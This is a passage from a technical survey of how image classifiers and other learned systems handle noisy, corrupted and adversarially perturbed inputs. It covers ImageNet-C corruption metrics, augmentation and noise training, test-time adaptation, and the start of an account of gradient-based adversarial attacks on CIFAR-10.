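# Robustness of learned systems to noisy, damaged and adversarial inputs

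## What it means for a learned system to be robust to bad inputs

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps giving correct answers when its inputs are worse than the ones it learned from, or just different. A learned system, or model, is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. An image classifier, for instance, is trained by adjusting millions of numerical parameters until its answers match the labels on a large set of photographs. Researchers usually judge a model by its clean accuracy, the share of undisturbed test inputs it gets right. Clean accuracy does not measure how well the model handles photographs taken through a dirty lens, recordings that crackle or files that somebody has tampered with.

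A model works from measurements of the world. A camera, for example, turns the light from a pedestrian on a road into an array of numbers, and the model computes an answer from that array. A disturbance can enter at any point before that computation. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, list fifteen kinds of image damage, which arise at different stages. Fog hangs between object and camera, frost forms on the lens, noise appears in low light, bit errors corrupt single pixels, and JPEG compression leaves artefacts in the stored file. An adversary usually edits the finished pixels. Whatever the cause, the model receives only the changed array. Damage to the training data, including wrong labels, is a different problem. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) calls it "poisoning" and distinguishes it from "evasion",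 its term for small perturbations of inputs.

### Three measures

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of robustness. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found that the research largely lacked a mathematical definition and that authors often conflated several problems that need separate treatment. Three quantities cover most of what researchers measure.

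One is average accuracy over a set of corruptions. A corruption is a change to an input, such as noise, blur or a typo, that takes no account of the model that will read it. Let *D* be the distribution of ordinary inputs *x* with their correct answers *y*, let *f* be the model, and let *C* be a collection of corruptions, each with some probability of occurring. Hendrycks and Dietterich then define

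$$\text{average accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

To calculate this, one applies each corruption to the test inputs, measures the share of correct answers, and averages over corruptions. Ideally, the probabilities in *C* would match how often each kind of damage occurs in life, but ImageNet-C, the benchmark of damaged photographs introduced in the same paper, gives equal weight to its fifteen types of corruption at each of five severity levels that the designers set. The result is therefore an average over the corruptions the designers chose, and does not predict accuracy on images from any particular camera.

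Such an average can also hide how the gap between models changes with severity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The four had the same architecture but different training data. Their failure rates were within 5% of one another at the lightest severity of ImageNet-C but ranged from 29.6% to 51.6% at the heaviest.

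Worst-case accuracy replaces the average with an opponent. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within a stated limit, to make a particular model err. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε: a cap on the distance between the altered input and the original. For images the usual distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 4/255 lets the adversary move every value by up to four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Then

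$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big).$$

A system is robust on an input only if no permitted change δ makes its answer wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, express this condition as an error, taking the worst δ separately for each input. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a shorthand that puts the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, it makes the adversary choose one δ to use on every image, which is a much weaker adversary than the one most researchers have in mind. Since nobody can check every δ for a large network, researchers run attacks and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still right after the strongest attack tried, and a better attack can only lower that share.

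The remaining quantity, stability, drops the correct answer altogether. If *E* is a collection of slight changes, such as a shift by one pixel or a faint brightening, then

$$\text{stability} = \mathbb{E}_{e\sim E}\Big[\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(f(e(x))=f(x)\big)\Big].$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich estimated how stable a classifier's answers are under small changes by showing it short sequences of frames in which a photograph slides, tilts or brightens in small steps, and counting how often its answer changed from one frame to the next. ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, changed its answer between frames 15.6% of the time when the photograph was only growing or shrinking.

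### Doing well on one measure and badly on another

A program that answers "goldfish" to every picture is perfectly stable, but it is right on only about one in a thousand images from ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 categories from which ImageNet-C comes. Real networks show milder versions of this gap between stability and accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich scale their error scores so that AlexNet, an older network, gets 100 and lower is better. VGG-19 scored worse than ResNet-18 on corruptions (88.9 against 84.7) but better on changes of answer between frames (66.9 against 72.8).

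The gap between average and worst case is wider. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet classifiers on both. After adversarial training, in which inputs are attacked afresh at each training step, the large convolutional network ConvNeXt-L had a robust accuracy of 60.1% at an attack budget of 4/255, the best of any convolutional network they tried. But it scored only 40.7 on ImageNet-C (100 minus the AlexNet-scaled error, so higher is better), compared with 55.4 for the same architecture after ordinary training and 63.7 after pre-training on a larger image collection. Some of that deficit reflects lower accuracy on clean images, which adversarial training cut from 84.3% to 78.1%. Pre-training had the opposite effect on Swin networks, which have a different design. It raised Swin-B's ImageNet-C score from 45.6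 to 56.4, but Liu and colleagues found that it made Swin networks easier to attack.

Later models have not closed the gap. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used ordinary CLIP and DINO models to judge how similar two images look, and found that their accuracy under adversarial attack was consistently near zero. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that versions of CLIP hardened against attack in most cases handled natural variation in images worse than ordinary CLIP did.

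Why should a model that shrugs off large random changes fail on tiny chosen ones? Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through the simplest case, a linear model, whose boundary between two answers is flat. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each number in an input, and suppose the model then errs with probability μ. The distance from the clean input to the nearest error is

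$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, *d* is about 0.23. The small colour images of CIFAR-10, another standard test set, consist of 3,072 numbers each, and noise of that strength moves such an image by about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. So a model that is right 99% of the time after random moves of length 5.54 has an error 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. Random noise spends almost all of its length in directions that have nothing to do with the boundary. An adversary spends everything in the one direction that does.

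Real networks have curved boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several image classifiers, they found them at roughly the distances predicted for a flat boundary. Average-case and worst-case robustness are therefore connected, at least for Gaussian noise, and lowering the error rate in noise tends to move the nearest error farther away. The connection does not extend to every corruption. Under the most severe change of contrast, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary model.

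Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, traced much of this to spatial frequency, meaning how fine or coarse the patterns in an image are. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both make a model rely more on coarse patterns. This helps against noise, which obscures fine detail, but hurts against fog and loss of contrast, which alter the coarse patterns.

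### The correct answer has to survive

All three measures assume, as Ford and colleagues state openly, that the right answer for the disturbed input is the same as for the clean one. Each measure goes wrong in a different way when this assumption fails. In the average, a photograph covered in static keeps its old label, so the model is marked wrong for failing to identify an image that nobody could name. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* points out that heavy noise or blur can make pictures unrecognisable even to people. In the stability measure, a model scores higher for keeping its answer even when a small change really does turn one thing into another and the answer should change.

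Tramèr and colleagues showed how misleading the assumption can be for worst-case robustness. They used a model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a proof that for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could move its answer away from the original label. They then made changes within that limit that altered the digit itself, so that people looking at the result named a different number. The model agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and on 12% of those altered by hand, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The proof was correct, but the limit was large enough to allow changes that made the original label wrong.

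A smaller budget only partly solves the problem, because distance in pixels tracks meaning poorly. For a given image, a harmless change may be larger than one that alters the content. If the budget is below the smallest change that alters the content, the model may still fail on harmless changes outside the budget. A larger budget includes changes that alter the content, so a model that gives the same answer throughout it must be wrong about some images. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure without this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

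### Lost information and misread information

Accuracy can fall on disturbed inputs for two reasons. The disturbance may have destroyed information, so that no method could recover the answer from that input. Or the input may still contain enough information but the model uses it poorly, in which case a better model could avoid the error.

A small example that can be solved exactly shows the difference between the two. A quantity is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and two sensors measure it. The first adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the second adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The best rule divides each reading by its noise variance, which gives weights of 4 and 100, and answers with the sign of the total. Suppose training has found exactly this rule. When the true value is +1, the total has a mean of 104 and a standard deviation of √(4² × 0.5² + 100² × 0.1²),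 about 10.2. The sign is wrong only if the total falls more than ten standard deviations below its mean, so the rule practically never errs.

Now the second sensor degrades in use, and its noise rises to 2. The total still averages 104, but its standard deviation is about 200, so the old rule errs with probability Φ(−0.52), or about 30%. With weights suited to the new conditions, 4 and 0.25, the total averages 4.25 with a standard deviation of about 2.06, and the probability of error is Φ(−2.06), or about 2%. No rule can do better on these readings. Of the old rule's 30 percentage points of error, roughly 2 come from lost information and 28 from still giving a large weight to a sensor that should now have very little.

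| Rule (weights on the two sensors) | Error, second sensor's noise at 0.1 | Error, second sensor's noise at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 100 | practically 0% | about 30% |
| 4 and 0.25 | about 1.7% | about 2% |

The reweighted rule does worse in the original conditions because it discards the better sensor. Neither set of weights is best in both conditions, so a system that does well in both needs some way to detect which one holds. Test-time adaptation attempts this by adjusting a trained model to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use.

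According to Yin and colleagues, image classifiers end up in the same position as the old rule. Photographs contain many cues that predict the label, and ordinary training rewards a model for using any of them, even the fragile ones. When they stripped images of everything except fine detail almost invisible to people, networks trained on what was left still reached about 50% accuracy on ImageNet. Like the second sensor, fine detail is useful, but noise ruins it just as easily.

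Nobody can compute the best possible rule for photographs, so researchers have to estimate the division between the two losses, often by asking people to name the object. If people still can, the information is there and the model's failure was avoidable. Human failure is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because those same experiments show that a network can use detail that people cannot see.

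The degraded sensor is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A shift can also occur without damage, as when photographs from a new source are sharp but still harder for the model. For these shifts, researchers use effective robustness, which compares the model's accuracy on the new data with what its accuracy on the original test set would predict.

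The example also shows a failure of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If the old rule turned its total into a probability using the noise levels from training, it would give more than 99.99% confidence on about 98% of the degraded readings, while being right 70% of the time. Abstention, which means declining to answer or handing over to a person when the input looks too poor, would need a signal other than this confidence. It could use the second sensor's readings, about half of which now fall beyond ±1.5, where almost none fell before.

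The eight cases examine the following systems and disturbances.

| System | Disturbance |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Noise, blur and weather added to photographs |
| Classifiers of CIFAR-10 images | Worst-case pixel changes within a budget |
| Classifiers that add random noise to their own inputs | Any change within a distance that a proof covers |
| Models for photographs and recordings | Newly collected data, with no damage added |
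| Language models | Misspelt and cluttered text |
| Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures | Damaged images |
| Robots that act on what a camera shows | Disturbed camera images |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Glare, fog and dust |

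## Photographs with added noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by using software to create 75 damaged versions of each photograph in the ImageNet validation set, applying fifteen corruptions at five severities each. Three of the corruptions add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise), four blur the image (defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom), four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Where possible, they varied the damage between images, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. The damage can range from hard to notice to so heavy that little of the object remains visible.

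The benchmark is meant to test models on unfamiliar damage, so Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on its fifteen corruptions. Researchers may train on other distortions, and they can use four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for tuning.

### Corruption error and its two averages

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that model *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error adds this up over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

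$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is a model's error rate on each corruption divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the fifteen corruptions and written as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates adjusts for difficulty, since AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under brightness changes. It also makes a percentage point of error on brightness count about 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise.

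AlexNet's average error on images with Gaussian noise is 88.6%. ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, has a corruption error of 80 on these images, which means its error is 80% of AlexNet's, or about 71%. Its mean corruption error (mCE) across all corruption types is 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet by definition.

Relative corruption error subtracts each model's clean error first, so that only the loss caused by the damage remains:

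$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error by 47 points, from 23.9% to 71%, and AlexNet's by 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio of ResNet-50's increase to AlexNet's is 1.04. For JPEG compression the ratio is 1.32, because ResNet-50's error rises by about 23 points and AlexNet's by 17. The average errors in the table below are calculated from the published figures for each corruption.

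| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error on damaged images | 78.9% | about 61% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 35.4 | about 37 |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error fell by about 20 percentage points on clean images and by about 18 on damaged ones. ResNet-50 therefore has a better mCE because it recognises objects better in general, even though its error rises slightly more than AlexNet's when images are damaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed.

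A low relative mCE is a good sign only if the model's error on undamaged pictures is also low, because a poor model has little accuracy to lose. A program that answers "goldfish" to every picture is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without damage, so it gets a perfect relative mCE of 0 despite an mCE of about 129.

Some networks of the same period improved on both. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, had a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. DenseNet-121, which passes the output of each layer to many later ones, made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but had a relative mCE of 92.8. Pruning networks to make them smaller had the opposite effect.

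ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark, measures stability with the short frame sequences described earlier. For *m* sequences of *n* frames, the flip probability is

$$\text{FP}^f = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big],$$

the share of steps at which the answer changes. In the noise sequences, where frames do not build on one another, each frame's answer is set against that for the clean image instead. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability and averaging over ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate, which was 58.0 for ResNet-50 and 43.2 for ResNeXt-101. Progress on one benchmark need not appear on the other. Networks that process an image at several scales at once lowered mCE to about 73 but made answers no more stable.

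### Texture and fine detail

One explanation for these failures is that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. Noise and snow disrupt texture long before they hide an outline, so a model that depends on texture loses the information it uses sooner than one that depends on shape.

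A network can classify many ImageNet photographs correctly without learning shape. One restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show how the parts of an object fit together, had the right answer among its top five for 70.0% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which removes the link between texture and label. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time. Training on both the repainted and original images lowered mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, although none of the fifteen corruptions was in the training set.

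That result fits the texture explanation but doesn't prove it, because repainting also exposes a network to a much wider range of images. The network trained only on repainted images did worse than the ordinary one on blur. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also cites large-scale tests in which several explanations of this type did not hold up.

Yin and colleagues tested the same weakness by adding one wave pattern at a time to each image, at a fixed strength, and recording the error for each spatial frequency. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. But Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and architecture.

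Hendrycks and Dietterich tried filtering noise out of the images first with a standard denoising method, but ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest this was probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise, blurring them slightly.

### Training on noise

The alternative is to add noise during training. In 1995 the machine-learning researcher Christopher Bishop showed that a small amount of it acts as a penalty on functions that change steeply. Suppose a model outputs a single number *f*(*x*), training minimises its squared distance from a target *y*, and each component of the input receives independent noise with mean zero and variance η². Expanding *f* to second order and averaging over the noise gives

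$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\epsilon)-y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \eta^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \eta^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla^2 f(x).$$

Near the best solution, the errors *f*(*x*) − *y* average to zero at each *x*, so the last term nearly vanishes over the whole training set. This leaves the ordinary loss plus η² times the squared slope of the function, so the model learns to respond less sharply to changes in its input.

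A linear model shows which changes it stops responding to. If the input varies independently along each direction, noise of variance η² multiplies the weight on a direction of variance λ by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\eta^2}.$$

With η² = 0.01, a direction of variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight and a direction of variance 0.01 keeps half. Photographs vary far more in their coarse patterns than in their fine detail, so noise mostly reduces the weight on fine detail. Yin and colleagues measured the pattern this predicts in a deep network, even though deep networks are not linear and the noise used in practice is often too strong for the approximation. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise of varying strength and compared its accuracy with an ordinary ResNet-50's.

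| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% |
| Impulse noise | 42.1% | 67.9% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% |

Training on noise made of coarse patterns can make a network worse at handling fog. Yin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Frequency therefore explains the trade-off for noise better than it explains the results for fog. They suggest that a network learns to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse patterns because photographs consist mostly of coarse patterns.

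Training a network on one kind of noise can fail to help it with another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), a network trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. Even networks trained on eight types of image at once scored only 11 to 14% on whichever of the two noises was left out of training. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on the omitted noise scored above 70%.

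These results seem to contradict the table, in which training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise by more than 25 points. The test conditions may explain some of the difference. The Geirhos experiment always added uniform noise to grey images at 30% contrast. Each training image had only one manipulation, so networks trained without uniform noise had no examples of that combination. Yin and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on every available corruption but one. When they left out impulse noise, accuracy on it was still 90.2%, compared with 54.3% after ordinary training, but the training set included two other kinds of noise.

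Adding noise during training helps most when it lowers the weight the model gives to the measurements that will later fail, as the example of the two sensors shows. Once the second sensor has degraded, the old rule is wrong 30% of the time. Training with equal extra noise on both sensors brings their weights closer together but never gives the first sensor the larger weight, and the error stays above 16%. Training with extra noise of standard deviation 2 on the second sensor alone gives almost exactly the right weights and an error of about 2%.

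### Augmentations that resemble the test

Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, can cover more kinds of damage. AugMix, the best-known method from this period, combines simple operations such as shifts, rotations and colour changes, either by applying them in sequence or by overlaying separately altered copies. AutoAugment uses a mixture of operations tuned for accuracy on undamaged images. Patch Gaussian adds noise in square patches, and DeepAugment distorts images by altering their representation inside a network.

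All of these augmentation methods lowered error on ImageNet-C. Two of them clearly overlap with the benchmark, since AutoAugment includes contrast changes and Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked how much of the improvement came from training images that happened to look like the test images. The resemblance can be less obvious, as when overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces something close to motion blur. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, models trained with overlaid geometric changes did much better on motion blur than the baseline, while overlaid colour changes didn't help.

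To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues described each transformation *t* by a vector *g*(*t*), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption *c* is then

$$d = \min_{a\in A}\big\|g(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[g(c)]\big\|,$$

where *A* is a large sample of the transformations that the method produces. They took the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. Across 512 combinations of basic operations on CIFAR-10, smaller distances went with lower error for most corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for twelve of the fifteen.

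An augmentation method might therefore score well because it resembles these fifteen corruptions, and the gain might not carry over to others. To check, Mintun and colleagues wrote thirty new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. They chose the corruptions before seeing how the augmentation methods performed on them. The new set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles and ripple-like waves. The error rates in the table are not divided by AlexNet's.

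| ResNet-50 training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Repainted images added | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian improves on standard training by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C and AugMix by 8.9, but on the new set of ten corruptions their gains fall to 1.1 and 5.3 points. Varied augmentation carried over better, probably because it is more likely to include something close to any given corruption. However, averages over only ten corruptions are sensitive to which ones are included. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would both be within 0.2 points of the baseline.

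Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to training data and corruptions to test data, which makes fifteen corruptions a very small test set. They argue that researchers should tune on one set of corruptions and test on another set that is unlike the first, just as they ordinarily tune and test on separate data. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C do not serve this purpose well because they are too similar to the fifteen.

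### Corruptions that overlap and corruptions that are missing

The fifteen are also less varied than the number suggests. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, define a model's robustness to a corruption, *R*, as its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its clean accuracy. They train one model on images with corruption 1, an identical one on images with corruption 2, and a standard one on clean images. The overlap between the corruptions is

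$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{\text{std}}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{\text{std}}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\},$$

where the superscript gives the model and the subscript the corruption in the test. The first fraction is the gain on corruption 2 from training on corruption 1, as a share of the gain from training on corruption 2 itself. The second reverses the roles. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 if training on either one does nothing for the other.

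In a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, the noises overlapped heavily with one another, and noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably. Three noises, four blurs and pixelation are eight of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a method that helps with damage to fine texture gets credit several times. Laugros and colleagues compared four ResNet-50 models with good ImageNet-C scores to a standard one. The four models' average corruption error was 10 to 22 points lower than the standard model's on those eight corruptions, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven.

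They also found that two ordinary kinds of damage, a uniform border around the image and a uniform square covering part of it, overlap with none of the fifteen. DeepAugment had the lowest mCE of the four models, about 61 by their figures, but its corruption error was 60 on borders and 72 on squares, against 53 and 63 for the standard model. Of the other three, all but AugMix were also worse than the standard model on both. A model chosen for its ImageNet-C score could therefore do worse on images from a camera with a sticker on its lens.

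### Larger pre-training and newer recipes

The gains from better training data and larger models depend less on the choice of corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on a large collection of weakly labelled images and measured errors of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar. This model is much larger than a ResNet-50, so its lead may not come from the data alone. Liu and colleagues compared models with the same architecture, which isolates the effect of the data, and found that pre-training lowered the mCE of ConvNeXt-L from 44.6 to 36.3.

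Yang and colleagues provide recent figures for models trained on ImageNet alone. A ResNet-50 with standard training has an mCE of 76.7, which stronger augmentation and better optimisation lower to 66.5. The equivalent score on ImageNet-C-bar falls further, from 79.4 to 66.1. ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network, has an mCE of 53.6 with a modern training recipe. The pre-trained ConvNeXt-L has an even lower mCE.

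To develop their own method, they first measured how steady each feature inside a network was, dividing the change a corruption caused in the feature by the size of the change in the image. Deeper layers had a smaller share of steady features. They then switched off half of the first layer's features, and the network lost less accuracy on damaged images when it kept the steadier half than when it kept the less steady half. Their training method keeps the steadiest first-layer filters early in training and replaces the others with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of them.

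This lowered the mCE of ConvNeXt-base from 53.6 to 50.7, with a similar gain on ImageNet-C-bar, but reduced clean accuracy by about a point. The gap that Mintun and colleagues described in 2021 is still present in 2026. Adding the method to AugMix on a ResNet-50 improved mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 but slightly worsened the score on ImageNet-C-bar, from 74.8 to 75.4.

Comparing results across papers can be misleading, even for the same named method on the same architecture. AugMix alone gives an mCE of 72.8 in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, while the AugMix model that Laugros and colleagues tested has an mCE of about 66. This difference is larger than many of the improvements reported for new methods.

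Simulated weather is also an imperfect substitute for real weather. Yang and colleagues applied their method to Mask2Former, a system that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its score rose by 6.3 points on photographs with artificial damage but fell by 0.2 points on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Other experiments test whether gains on synthetic damage carry over to newly collected photographs in general.

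### Adapting to the damage in use

Training has to anticipate the damage, whereas test-time adaptation can respond to whatever arrives. The simplest version uses batch normalisation, a component of many image networks that rescales each internal feature *z* as

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, normally fixed after training, and γ and β are learned parameters. Fog or noise shifts the mean and spread of many features, so the stored μ and σ no longer match them. Adaptation recalculates μ and σ from the current batch of test images and needs no labels.

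Normalisation corrects a shift in the readings but does little about a loss of reliability, as the two-sensor example shows. Suppose the second sensor stays precise but begins to read 1.5 too low. The old rule then gives −1 every time and is wrong half the time. Subtracting the average of the current readings fixes this almost completely, as long as +1 and −1 are equally common among them. If the sensor instead becomes noisy, with a standard deviation of 2, rescaling its readings to their old spread reduces its effective weight from 100 to about 45. The error falls only from 30% to 29%, because the first sensor's weight is still 4.

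Subtracting the batch average can also do harm. If every reading in the batch comes from a true value of +1, the subtraction removes the signal, and the rule does no better than guessing. A camera that films the same kind of object for an hour produces batches like this. Small batches are also risky, because the average of four independent readings is typically off by half a standard deviation.

Tent, a widely used extension, also adjusts γ and β while the model is in use. It changes them in whatever direction makes the model's answers more confident, by lowering the entropy

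$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to category *k*. Yang and colleagues compared such methods on a stream of ImageNet-C images at the heaviest severity. Accuracy was 31.5% with new batch statistics alone, 37.3% with Tent and 42.1% with EATA, a later method that skips inputs it judges unreliable. They give no figure for the same network without adaptation, so the comparison ranks the methods but does not measure the total benefit. Even the best of the eight they tried, at 42.2%, was wrong on more than half of the images.

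Tent's objective is flawed because it doesn't measure whether an answer is right. A model that labels every image "goldfish" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. If a model starts out mostly wrong on heavily damaged images, each adjustment can make it more certain of its mistakes, and the adjustments carry over to the next images, even if those are undamaged.

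## Worst-case pixel changes on CIFAR-10

An adversary, unlike fog or camera noise, picks the change that does most harm to a particular model. Researchers have studied this most closely on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The task is to name which of ten things, such as a horse, a ship or a frog, an image shows. The adversary may change all 3,072 colour values, each by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this problem, includes an ordinarily trained network that classifies 94.78% of the clean images correctly and 0.00% of the attacked ones. After years of work, the best network on the leaderboard gets about 74% of attacked images right.

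### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a model multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and answers "horse" if the total is positive. A change δ shifts this score by the sum of $w_i\delta_i$. To lower the score as far as the budget ε allows, the adversary moves every input by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which gives a shift of size

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

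With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each input changes the score by about 0.0003, but these contributions all have the same sign and add up to 0.96. If the signs of the input changes are random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √3072, or 0.017. If the score is the log-odds of "horse" and starts at 0.9, the initial probability is 71%. The aligned change lowers it to 48% and flips the answer, while a typical random change moves it by less than half a percentage point.

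The aligned shift is √3072, or about 55, times as large as the random one. This factor grows with the number of inputs, and would be about 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers.

For a linear model, the worst case also has an exact formula. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the loss ℓ fall as the score moves towards the correct side. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\ell\Big(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big).$$

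Training against the adversary is therefore equivalent to ordinary training in which the correct answer's score must lead by an extra ε Σ|*w*ᵢ|. Each nonzero weight increases this margin, so training may give no weight to an input that helps only slightly, even though using it would improve accuracy on clean images.

### The gradient attack

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but its gradient supplies one locally. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each colour value, the direction that makes the network more wrong. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses this repeatedly. Writing *S* for the set of changes within the budget, α for the step size and *L* for the loss, each step is

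$$\delta^{t}=\text{proj}_{S}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big).$$

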